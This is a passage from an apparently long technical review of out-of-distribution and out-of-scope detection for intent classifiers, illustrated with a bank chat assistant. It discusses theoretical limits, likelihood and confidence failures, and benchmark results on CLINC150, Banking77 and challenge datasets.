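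| Nearest neighbour, cosine | None for the score itself | None | Every training embedding | Embeddings | A search through the stored embeddings |
| Training on outliers | To train the classifier | Real, mixed or written | Nothing extra | Ability to train it | Almost none |

Storage is rarely a problem for a bank's assistant. With 150 intents and 768 dimensions, Mahalanobis distance needs about 700,000 stored numbers. A nearest-neighbour score for 15,000 training utterances needs about 11.5 million, or under 50 megabytes at 32-bit precision. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images. The likelihood ratio needs much more computation because two large models have to process every message.

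Limited access to the model can rule out more scoring methods than cost does. A company that rents a classifier through an outside service may receive only the probabilities, which are not enough to recover the energy. It could still compute distances with its own embedding model, but that model would lack the compact groups of the bank's intents that fine-tuning produces.

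## Theory and simulation of what detection can achieve

Every score described so far depends on an assumption about what unfamiliar messages look like, and several mathematical results show that no formula can do without one. Other results, and simulations in which the true distributions are known, show how well detection can work under particular assumptions.

### No score works against everything

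In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) considered an idealized detector that knows the ID distribution $P$ exactly and gives each input a single numerical score. They proved that if the score doesn't fully determine the input, some other distribution $Q$ produces exactly the same distribution of scores as $P$, so the detector's AUROC against $Q$ is 50%.

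Suppose customers send ten different messages equally often, and the score is a message's true probability. All ten score 10%. A source that sends only "Freeze my account" also scores 10% every time, so the detector can't tell it from ordinary traffic. This matters little to the bank, because it supports freeze requests. When the score is the exact probability, a source with the same distribution of scores can only send messages that customers also send. MSP doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier example, it gave the soup question and the freeze request the same score, 0.991, so a source of kitchen questions could produce the same distribution of scores as the bank's customers.

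Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath illustrate the theorem with points from $P$, a round bell-shaped distribution in two dimensions. They made $Q$ by moving every point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The density of $P$ depends only on that distance, so a density score does no better than chance at separating $Q$ from $P$, even though all of $Q$ lies on one line. A detector that checked for that line would catch every point in $Q$, but it would miss points on any other line. A hundred points from $Q$, viewed together, would clearly form a line, which is one reason a change in overall traffic is easier to detect than a single unfamiliar message.

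Their second result is that no detector can perfectly separate $P$ from $Q$ if the two overlap, meaning that both can produce the same input. For example, "What's my balance" is the same text whether it comes from a customer or a phrasebook.

When ID and OOD inputs overlap, the true ID distribution isn't the best basis for a score. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs are numbers with mean 0, OOD inputs are numbers with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by the true ID density ranks numbers as less familiar the farther they are from zero in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model that places the ID mean far to the left ranks lower numbers as more familiar, and its AUROC is 92.1%. The wrong model does better only because it misplaces the ID mean on the side away from the OOD inputs. If the OOD mean were −2, its AUROC would be only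 7.9%, while the true density's would still be 85.5%.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath produced the same effect with a neural network. They treated a trained image generator as the true distribution and briefly trained a second network on 40,000 of its images. The second network fitted the generator's images less well than the generator did, but was slightly better at distinguishing them from photographs of celebrities, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%.

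### Learning from familiar examples alone

A real detector has only a sample of ID inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when such a sample is enough. They call a particular mixture of an ID and an OOD distribution a *domain*. Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if some algorithm satisfies, for every domain $D$ in it,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_D(h)\right]\le\epsilon(n)$$

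Here $S$ is a sample of $n$ ID examples, $A(S)$ is the rule the algorithm learns from it, $R_D$ is the expected error, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules the model can represent. The bound $\epsilon(n)$ must shrink to zero as $n$ grows and be the same for every domain.

Detection is not learnable over the collection of all domains if the model can represent at least two different ways of flagging inputs. This is again because ID and OOD messages can overlap. In the extreme case, the ID and OOD sources send identical messages. If $\alpha$ is the OOD share, accepting everything gives an error rate of $\alpha$, and flagging everything gives $1-\alpha$. Accepting everything is better only when $\alpha$ is below one half, but $\alpha$ cannot be estimated from a sample of ID messages.

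Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- for every input, the model can represent some rule that flags it;
- the model has a finite VC dimension, a measure of capacity equal to the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide into two groups in every possible way;
- there is no finite limit on how many distinct inputs a rule can accept.

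Ordinary neural networks with continuous inputs generally meet all three conditions. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a model can learn from labelled examples of every class. In OOD detection, the training data contains no examples of the OOD class, and OOD inputs may lie in any gap between the ID ones, however narrow.

Fang and colleagues studied fully connected networks that detect out-of-distribution inputs by thresholding softmax or energy scores. They found that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, a large enough network can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text technically meets this condition, though a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $3.5\times10^{89}$ messages of 20 tokens. With enough data, a rule that accepted only messages it had already seen would also succeed, but a bank with a hundred examples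 per intent has far too little data for that.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves matching impossibility theorems for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on the share of OOD inputs.

Fang and colleagues state that if every OOD input lies more than some distance $\tau$ from every ID input, detection with the nearest-neighbour score approaches the lowest possible error as the sample grows, provided that the input space is bounded and closed and the ID classes are learnable. They warn that near-OOD detection may not be learnable, because near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID inputs, and they leave its theory as an open question.

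*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) starts from a simple rule that flags any input some OOD distribution could produce, given the developer's assumptions and the ID examples. If the developer assumes a gap of $\tau$ between ID and OOD inputs, the rule accepts an input within $\tau$ of a training example and flags all others. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the ID region.

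They also distinguish two kinds of success. In *uniform* learning, the developer can know in advance how many examples will give the desired accuracy. In *non-uniform* learning, enough examples will eventually give that accuracy, but the number needed depends on the distribution and has no fixed limit.

| Assumption about the inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
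| A gap of more than $\tau$ | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID density | Possible | Impossible |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The results in the other rows are less pessimistic, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties of this kind.

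Detection that is possible in theory can still require far too many examples. If ID embeddings filled a 768-dimensional ball of radius $2\tau$, covering it with balls of radius $\tau$ would take at least $2^{768}$ examples, or about $10^{231}$. Real embeddings vary mainly in far fewer directions, which is presumably why distance scores work. The gap between ID and OOD inputs also has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. A classifier's embeddings may not separate soup from bank accounts, even though people can easily tell them apart.

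### Probable but unfamiliar

Likelihood scores work only if the model assigns low probability to unfamiliar inputs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a well-known counterexample from image models, in which a generative model trained on pictures of clothing gives handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the model or in scoring by likelihood.

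One explanation is that likely inputs need not be typical ones. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But all heads almost never comes up, because so many sequences have roughly 75 heads. Those sequences form the *typical set*. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed flagging inputs outside the model's typical set, whether their likelihoods are unusually high or unusually low. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between typical and probable inputs.

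Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that if this is true of the data and not just of the model, digits must be possible but very rare draws from the clothing distribution, which they find implausible. They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice, because replacing one of its 75-head sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability.

They blame estimation error instead, and a small error is enough. Suppose a million ID inputs each have a probability of $10^{-6}$, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to 10,000 OOD inputs. Each OOD input then has a probability of $10^{-6}$, while each ID input has $0.99\times10^{-6}$. Every OOD input now scores higher than every ID input, so the AUROC is zero. Yet the average log-likelihood of ID inputs has fallen only from −13.8155 to −13.8256, and 99% of the model's samples are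 still ID.

The assumption that the distributions don't overlap is untestable, as they acknowledge, so the dispute may never be fully settled. But Nalisnick and colleagues found that their method's results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. Estimation error fits this variation better, since the data had not changed. A developer can use a typicality check without resolving the dispute, because the check can catch suspiciously high likelihoods whatever their cause.

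Even a perfect estimate of $p(x)$ would not be enough to compute the best score, which also depends on the OOD density. Likelihood ratios are meant to correct for this. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, in which a model of individual breeds makes every dog look 100 times less familiar than any cat. The same could happen at the bank if balance and freeze requests were equally common but customers phrased balance requests in 1,000 ways and freeze requests in 10.

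They also used image embeddings to test how a model's fit to the ID data relates to its detection performance. They gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix in a Mahalanobis detector with the identity matrix, which turns it into a Euclidean one. The model's fit to the ID data steadily worsened while its AUROC steadily rose. This shows that a better model of the ID data can be a worse detector. It doesn't show that Euclidean distance is better in general, since Mahalanobis distance has often outperformed the alternatives on intent data.

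### What confidence misses and density picks up

Arora and colleagues used their split between semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$ to explain why classifier confidence and density fail on different inputs. For a given input, Bayes' rule gives

$$\begin{aligned}p(y\mid x)&\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)\\&=p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)\\&\propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)\end{aligned}$$

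The first line leaves out $p(x)$, which is the same for every intent. The second splits the input into its two parts. Background features are independent of the label, so $p(\phi_b\mid y)$ is also the same for every intent and drops out in the third line. If a customer asks for a freeze in a formal letter, the unusual style multiplies the figure for each intent by the same tiny factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

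Density keeps it:

$$\log p(x)=\log p(\phi_s)+\log p(\phi_b)$$

An unusual value of either part lowers the score.

The second line of the derivation requires the two parts to be independent within each intent, which is a stronger condition than the overall independence that Arora and colleagues state. Real language can violate it. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering, so the word's sentiment depends on the topic even if films and cars get equally good reviews. The derivation also concerns the true $p(y\mid x)$, whereas a trained classifier may have learned background cues that happened to correlate with a label in its training data.

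To remove such errors, Arora and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the best possible classifier and the exact density. Two equally common classes followed Gaussian distributions in 200 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every dimension. The semantic features had a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the background features had a mean of 0 in both.

The simulation of semantic shift used 40 semantic and 160 background dimensions. It varied the proportion of semantic features that the ID and OOD data shared in steps of 10%, and averaged the results over 20 random draws. Both the confidence and density detectors were at chance when the data shared all of these features and almost perfect when they shared none. In between, confidence generally did better. The simulation of background shift moved the background means of both classes and varied the number of background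 dimensions. Density improved as the shift grew, but confidence did not.

The settings are simple enough to calculate the difference for two shifts that each move the centre of a class by about 6.3 units. In the first, half of the semantic features move to 20 dimensions that used to be background. In the second, all 160 background means move by 0.5.

| Shift | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of density |
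|---|---|---|
| Half of the semantic features replaced | 99% | 90% |
| All background means moved | 50% | 90% |

Confidence performs better in the first row because it depends only on the 40 dimensions that separate the classes. The density score also includes random variation in the other 160, which partly hides the shift. Arora and colleagues found much the same division between the two scores on most of their pairs of real datasets.

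The simulation favors confidence as a detection score, though, because its OOD inputs lose some of the features that identify a class. They fall between the two classes, so the classifier is less sure of them. If the OOD inputs had semantic means of 2 and −2, the classifier would be *more* confident about them than about ID inputs, and the AUROC of confidence would be close to zero. The soup question is closer to this case because it contains a strong cue for the freeze intent.

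### Whether a classifier can answer the question

Li and colleagues consider such failures a direct consequence of how detectors use classifiers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards a classifier for features that separate the known classes, and for nothing else.
2. Scores such as MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance depend on an input only through those features.
3. Two inputs with the same features therefore get the same score, wherever they came from.
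4. Some unfamiliar inputs have the same features as familiar ones.

A low score indicates that an input has unusual features or that the classifier gives similar probabilities to several known labels, but neither means that the input came from another distribution. At the bank, the word "freeze" may be enough to separate freeze requests from balance and transfer requests. Training then doesn't reward the classifier for encoding what is to be frozen. If a message about freezing an account and one about freezing soup end up with the same embedding, no score computed from that embedding can separate them.

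#### Four ways to fail

Their clearest case of *overlapping features* is a classifier trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but using Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Telling cats from vehicles requires few of the features that tell cats from dogs.

For larger models, one paper trained a linear classifier directly on the embeddings of both ID and OOD images, whereas ordinary detectors have no OOD examples to train on. The classifier still couldn't fully separate the difficult pairs. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these embeddings. That is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might do better, but it's hard to see how a detector without OOD examples would find that boundary.

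*Irrelevant features* hurt detection even when useful ones are present. The bank's embeddings might encode a message's politeness, length and spelling as well as its purpose, and a distance score counts them all. Keeping only the directions that best separated the ID images from a given OOD set raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which OOD inputs to expect.

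*Ambiguous ID inputs*, such as the request to move money and lock the account, cause the opposite error: the detector flags them as OOD. This is why the AUROC is about 60% on photographs with several valid labels.

*Confident OOD inputs* are those that a classifier assigns to a known class with high confidence. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks. Larger classifiers did no better than chance at detecting close-up images of striped textures. Across 14 image models and three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

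Nearly all of these experiments use images. The exception is a test of BART, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, which contains the same kind of sentence pairs but takes its text from image captions, FPR95 was 95.6% for MSP and 95.0% for energy. Random guessing would give 95%. But SNLI is a background shift with the same three labels, so a developer may want the model to accept these pairs. The results on QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, are more worrying, with an FPR95 of 82.6% for MSP and 88.3% for energy. Neither test involves intents, so the argument applies to the bank by analogy, and these figures can't be used to estimate how often its detector would fail.

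#### The usual remedies

Li and colleagues then tested several remedies. Adding a distance score to MSP helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other image sets. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits, and it lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on altered or differently sourced images of *known* classes. Similarly, a bank's classifier could start to misclassify formal letters that it used to classify correctly.

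Adding a class for unfamiliar inputs worked only when the training outliers resembled the test inputs. A classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Their argument against ensembles applies to methods that treat disagreement as a sign that an input is OOD, whether the disagreement is among several models or across a range of plausible parameters for one model. (Layer ensembles are different because they combine embeddings from within one model.) More ID data narrows the range of plausible parameters, so disagreement should fade even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, which varied only the last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew, until it approached that of a single model.

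That experiment is weaker evidence against ensembles of separately trained networks. Large networks can agree on every familiar input and still disagree on unfamiliar ones, and more familiar data may not remove those differences. But if none of the networks represents what is being frozen, they will all agree on the soup example.

Scaling up the model and its training data improves detection, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the training data, MSP had an FPR95 of 77.4% with a standard network, ResNet-50, and 56.2% with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. The linear classifier trained with OOD examples still had an error of over 5% when it used the large network's embeddings.

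#### Replies to the critique

The first premise is the easiest to attack. A pretrained language model's embeddings may already distinguish soup from bank accounts, because predicting ordinary text requires that distinction, and a classifier built on the model can use them. Li and colleagues largely accept this point. They found that diverse pretraining generally improves detection, with a sharp jump when the pretraining images include some that resemble the OOD ones, and they describe such pretraining as softening the mismatch. Uppaal and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since they got perfect separation from a pretrained text model, though on a very easy pair of datasets. Fine-tuning can still discard distinctions that the intents don't require, so the objection is stronger for embeddings that keep the distinctions learned in pretraining.

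A second reply is that a detector can be useful without being general. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude from their theorem that researchers should specify which OOD distributions matter, and Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms. If most of a bank's unsupported messages concern mortgages and insurance, a detector that catches those is useful even if it misses questions about soup. Li and colleagues answer that in many settings, such as autonomous driving, the unfamiliar inputs are different each time. Banking chat is probably more repetitive than traffic, but their argument can't be used to calculate how often an unsupported message will look like a supported one, because that depends on what people ask.

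## Tests with questions written to fall outside the system's scope

Researchers without a live system can find out which unsupported questions get past a detector by having people write some and counting how many it catches. Larson and colleagues did this in 2019 when they built CLINC150, which has since become a standard test, including for layer ensembles and language models prompted with a list of intents.

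### Building CLINC150

Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers 20 cents a task. Workers first wrote questions and commands they might give an AI assistant, which the researchers used to define 150 intents, 15 in each of ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking. In later tasks, workers rephrased examples or responded to short scenarios. Each intent has 100 utterances for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing, for a total of 22,500 across all intents.

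Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope questions were mistakes by workers who tried to write an example of a supported intent but produced something that matched none of the 150. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts about topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four questions from any one prompt. The collection includes "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

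Only about 69% of the questions written for those prompts were out-of-scope. With 150 intents on the list, a writer can easily ask for something the system supports by accident, and checking for this requires someone who knows the whole list. The soup question is clearly out-of-scope for the bank, but CLINC150 has an intent for food expiration, with examples such as "is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator". Two careful annotators could disagree about whether a question about freezing leftovers belongs there.

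Both groups of questions came from the same kinds of workers and tasks, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a different style of writing. Larson and colleagues also converted everything to lower case and removed the final punctuation. To reduce the chance of a test question having a near-copy in the training data, they put all of a worker's supported requests in the same set (training, validation or test), and did the same for out-of-scope questions from the same prompt.

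Crowd workers imagining an assistant wrote the questions in CLINC150, not customers with a problem. Larson and colleagues also chose how many out-of-scope questions to include, and made them 1,000 of the 5,500 test questions (18%). The dataset can therefore show that a detector misses a plausible kind of question, but not how common that kind is in a bank's chat.

### Three detection schemes

Larson and colleagues compared three ways to catch the out-of-scope questions:

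- an extra class, which adds a 151st intent to the classifier and trains it on out-of-scope examples;
- a probability threshold, which rejects an utterance if the classifier's top probability is too low;
- two stages, in which one classifier decides whether an utterance is in scope and a second assigns an intent to whatever the first accepts.

In the two-stage scheme, supported training examples number 15,000 and far outnumber the out-of-scope ones, even when there are 250 of those. To correct this imbalance, Larson and colleagues either cut the supported examples to 1,000 for the first stage or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope examples. The results below are for BERT, the best of their classifiers on supported requests.

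| Scheme | Out-of-scope training questions | Supported requests classified correctly | Out-of-scope questions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Probability threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two stages, fewer supported examples | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two stages, Wikipedia sentences added | 250 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

In 2019, a classifier could sort supported requests almost perfectly and still give a wrong answer to about half of the unsupported ones. Rasa, a platform for building assistants, had the highest out-of-scope recall in any of the tests, at 66.0%. Its training data included 250 out-of-scope questions, and it classified 90.9% of supported requests correctly.

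The Wikipedia sentences helped some of the simpler classifiers but lowered BERT's recall. Encyclopedia prose is very different from a short question to an assistant, so BERT could probably learn to tell the two apart without learning much about which questions are out of scope.

Adding out-of-scope training questions improved detection. Larson and colleagues attribute this to their larger share of the training data, because most classifiers also caught more out-of-scope questions when the number of supported examples was halved. That explanation doesn't fit BERT well. Halving the supported examples raised the ratio of out-of-scope to supported examples from 0.7% to 1.3%, but BERT's recall barely moved, from 40.3% to 40.9%. Adding 150 out-of-scope questions raised the ratio only slightly higher, to 1.7%, yet recall jumped to 59.2%. The improvement seems to have required a wider variety of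 out-of-scope questions, which are more expensive to collect than supported ones.

### How the threshold affects the result

The 52.3% figure also depends on how Larson and colleagues set the threshold. They chose the value that gave the best overall score on the validation data, with out-of-scope treated as one more intent. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) points out that this gives very little weight to out-of-scope questions. If $A_{\text{in}}$ is accuracy on supported requests, $R_{\text{oos}}$ is out-of-scope recall and $r$ is the number of out-of-scope questions divided by the number of supported ones, overall accuracy is

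$$\frac{A_{\text{in}}+r\,R_{\text{oos}}}{1+r}$$

The validation data has 3,000 supported requests and 100 out-of-scope questions, so $r$ is 1/30. Giving up one point of accuracy is worthwhile only if it raises recall by more than 30 points.

The 2020 paper gave the two quantities equal weight by choosing the threshold that maximised their sum. Its RoBERTa classifier, which had no out-of-scope training examples, then classified 92.9% of supported requests correctly and caught 90.2% of out-of-scope questions. About 77% of its flags were right. The number of correct decisions shows why the two tuning rules disagree:

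| Accuracy and recall | 3,000 supported, 100 out-of-scope | 4,500 supported, 1,000 out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|
| 96.2% and 52.3% | 2,938 | 4,852 |
| 92.9% and 90.2% | 2,877 | 5,083 |

The first pair of rates gives fewer errors with the validation set's mix of questions, and the second gives fewer with the test set's. If all errors count equally, the two pairs give the same number of errors when about 8% of messages are out-of-scope. A bank that receives a smaller share would make fewer errors with the rates from 2019, despite their low recall. Larson and colleagues would object that missing an out-of-scope question is worse than raising a false alarm.

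Tuning explains only part of the improvement, because the model also changed. In the 2020 paper, a classifier built on lighter sentence embeddings caught only 64.6% of out-of-scope questions with the same equal weighting, even though it was more accurate than RoBERTa on supported requests. Better detection therefore needed both a suitable threshold and a model whose confidence separated supported requests from out-of-scope questions.

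The paper's own method gives RoBERTa the new utterance together with one training example to estimate the probability that they share an intent. The system repeats this for every training example and assigns the intent of the best match, or flags the utterance as out of scope if that match scores too low. Before training on intents, the model is trained on existing collections of sentence pairs to predict whether one sentence implies another.

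With only ten examples per intent, this method had an out-of-scope F1 of 82.1%, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples and 82.9% for one trained on all 100 examples per intent. But processing 1,500 pairs took about 1.5 seconds per message. Adding a fast embedding search to pick out the 20 most similar examples beforehand cut the time to 41 milliseconds and lowered F1 by only half a point.

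More recent results show the same trade-off. *AutoIntent* (Alekseev, Solomatin and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automatically chooses an embedding model, a classifier and a threshold. On CLINC150, the tool classified 96.1% of supported requests correctly, with an out-of-scope F1 of 76.8%. AutoGluon, a rival tool that they set up with an extra class for out-of-scope questions, was almost as accurate on supported requests, at 95.8%, but its F1 was 48.5%. Alekseev and colleagues attribute the higher F1 to their threshold tuning. RoBERTa had a higher F1 than AutoIntent in 2020 but was three points less accurate on supported requests, so it is hard to say which system is better without knowing how much each kind of error would harm a bank.

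Distance scores also do well on questions written to be out of scope. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* reports that the advantage of Mahalanobis distance was even clearer on CLINC150 than on its other datasets, and describes CLINC150 as less varied in wording and sentence structure. Talur and colleagues tested on ROSTD, a voice-assistant dataset that also includes unsupported requests, using five training examples per intent. They found that catching 95% of the unsupported requests meant also flagging 36% of supported ones with ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 19% with shrinkage. Both of these false-alarm rates varied by about nine points between runs.

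### Questions closer to the supported intents

A good score on CLINC150 may be weak evidence that an assistant built only for banking can detect out-of-scope questions. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) read 100 of the dataset's out-of-scope questions for *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* and found that four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards. Most of the test is therefore easy for a banking assistant, because the questions are clearly unrelated to banking.

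To get harder questions, Zhang and colleagues withheld intents instead of writing new examples. They removed five of the 15 intents in each of CLINC150's banking and credit-card domains, choosing ones that resembled those they kept. For example, they trained the banking classifier on an intent for blocked accounts but not on requests to freeze an account. They also withheld 27 of the 77 intents in Banking77, chosen at random. They tested classifiers on the withheld intents and on CLINC150's original out-of-scope questions, tuning a separate threshold for each. These are the results for RoBERTa with five training examples per intent.

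| Known intents | Unsupported questions | Supported requests classified correctly | Unsupported questions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from banking | CLINC150's own | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| 10 from banking | Withheld intents | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| 10 from credit cards | CLINC150's own | 81.2% | 96.7% |
| 10 from credit cards | Withheld intents | 64.5% | 86.8% |
| 50 from Banking77 | CLINC150's own | 62.1% | 93.9% |
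| 50 from Banking77 | Withheld intents | 43.0% | 83.1% |

The fall in recall on credit cards and Banking77 looks modest only because the classifier also lost a lot of accuracy. It caught 83% of the withheld Banking77 questions only by rejecting or mislabeling more than half of the supported ones.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the classifier's flags were right less often for the withheld banking intents (78.6%) than for CLINC150's own questions (92.9%). Most of that gap comes from the difference in test size. The classifier raised about 75 false alarms on supported requests in each test, but there were 1,000 general questions and only 350 from withheld intents. With 1,000 withheld questions and the same recall, about 91% of its flags would have been right.

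Shared words explain only part of the classifier's confusion between related intents. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs of intents it confused most and masked the five words that each pair shared most often, but most of the confusion remained. Masking removed "like", "credit" and "score" from a question about improving a credit score, leaving little more than a wish to make something better. The classifier assigned the masked question to the intent for changing a credit limit with 86% confidence.

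Shared words therefore aren't the whole cause, but the experiment doesn't rule them out as part of it. A sentence full of gaps is unlike anything in the training data, so the result may mainly show how readily a classifier becomes confident about strange input.

#### Hard questions from a language model

In 2023, another group of researchers used ChatGPT to write questions that share words with a supported intent but ask for something else. For each intent, they found the five most frequent words in its training examples, excluding very common words such as "the". They gave ChatGPT the intent's name, five examples and two of the words, and asked for a question that contained both words but was unrelated to the intent. For an intent about finding a lost phone, for instance, ChatGPT wrote a question about finding a lost pet.

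ChatGPT then checked its questions, first against the target intent and then against the dataset's full list of intents. Of 11,080 questions for five datasets, only 3,779 passed both checks, and the researchers removed another 47 by hand. Writing a question that falls just outside a long list of intents seems difficult for a language model too, although ChatGPT may have rejected some good questions.

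The researchers trained BERT only on supported requests and used its highest probability as the detection score. The "ordinary" questions below are CLINC150's own out-of-scope questions, except those that the other datasets support. ATIS contains requests for flight information, and HWU64 contains requests to a home assistant.

| Known intents from | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, hard | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, hard |
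|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 96.8% | 91.4% | 12.1% | 32.6% |
| Banking77 | 96.4% | 81.0% | 20.5% | 63.9% |
| ATIS | 96.4% | 95.3% | 17.9% | 24.5% |
| SNIPS | 95.6% | 86.4% | 22.3% | 40.0% |
| HWU64 | 92.1% | 91.7% | 39.2% | 46.2% |

On Banking77, a threshold that accepts 95% of supported requests would also accept nearly two thirds of the hard out-of-scope questions. Shared words mattered less on HWU64, where the ordinary out-of-scope questions were already difficult and the AUROC was almost the same for the hard ones.

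The researchers next added unsupported questions to BERT's training data as an extra class. Training on ordinary unsupported questions left the AUROC for CLINC150's hard questions almost unchanged, at 91.6%, while training on hard ones raised it to 98.8%. On Banking77, the two figures were 87.4% and 99.6%. Training on hard questions also improved detection of ordinary ones, though the gain was small on HWU64, where the AUROC rose from 92.1% to 92.4%.

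The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the method works. ChatGPT wrote the training and test questions from the same prompts and word pairs, so BERT could have learned how ChatGPT phrases out-of-scope questions. It would be fairer to train BERT on ChatGPT's questions and test it on hard questions written by people. Both sources would still miss questions that nobody anticipates. Starting from an intent's most frequent words produces questions about pets instead of phones, but it won't produce a message whose tone misleads the classifier, or a request for a product that the bank's competitors launched last week.

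### Inputs aimed at known weaknesses

*Challenge datasets* contain inputs designed to expose a particular flaw in language models. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* used eight such datasets to compare classifier confidence with perplexity. The confidence scores came from RoBERTa and the perplexity scores from GPT-2, which is about the same size. Both models were tuned on the in-distribution data.

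One test used film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. The other seven used pairs of sentences, with MNLI as the ID data. In MNLI, the classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The last column gives the AUROC of a simple word-based classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on 80% of the test data, to estimate how well a detector could do if it were trained on the kind of data it has to detect.

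| Test | How it differs from the ID data | Perplexity | Confidence | Trained on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited reviews | Small edits reverse the sentiment | 53.5% | 63.7% | 77.5% |
| HANS | Templates: the sentences share most words, but the first doesn't imply the second | 98.3% | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 44.5% | 60.5% | 99.9% |
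| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 42.4% | 61.7% | 99.8% |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | 19.6% | 51.6% | 100.0% |
| Spelling errors | One misspelt word in the first sentence | 43.9% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| Antonyms | The second sentence repeats the first with one word reversed | 4.5% | 55.3% | 97.3% |
| Numerical reasoning | The pair tests reasoning about quantities | 27.5% | 75.8% | 99.7% |

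#### Worse than chance

Several of the perplexity results are far below 50%, the AUROC expected from a score that carries no information. The AUROC of 4.5% on antonyms means that the antonym pair scored as more familiar than an ordinary MNLI pair in more than 95% of comparisons. Perplexity therefore separates these two groups very well but ranks them in the wrong order.

The cause is repetition. Once a phrase has appeared in a text, a language model usually gives its words a higher probability when they appear again, which raises the average. Suppose a ten-word sentence has an average probability of 0.1 per word, using the geometric mean that the perplexity score is based on. Adding "and true is true" once, with the same average, leaves the overall average at 0.1. If the next four copies have a probability of 0.9 per word, the average rises to 0.32, about three times that of the original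 sentence, even though the padded sentence is nonsense. Antonym pairs are also repetitive, because the second sentence repeats nearly all of the first.

A developer who noticed this might reverse the score, which would raise the result on antonyms from 4.5% to 95.5% but lower the result on HANS from 98.3% to 1.7%. The right direction depends on which inputs the system will receive. Arora and colleagues add that an attacker could use repetition to get past a detector based on perplexity.

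The negation and word-overlap tests add a single phrase to each otherwise ordinary MNLI example, so the extra words barely change the average. The 43.9% on spelling errors is harder to explain. Misspelt words should be less predictable, and Arora and colleagues don't say why these examples scored as slightly more familiar than normal ones.

#### Confident for the wrong reason

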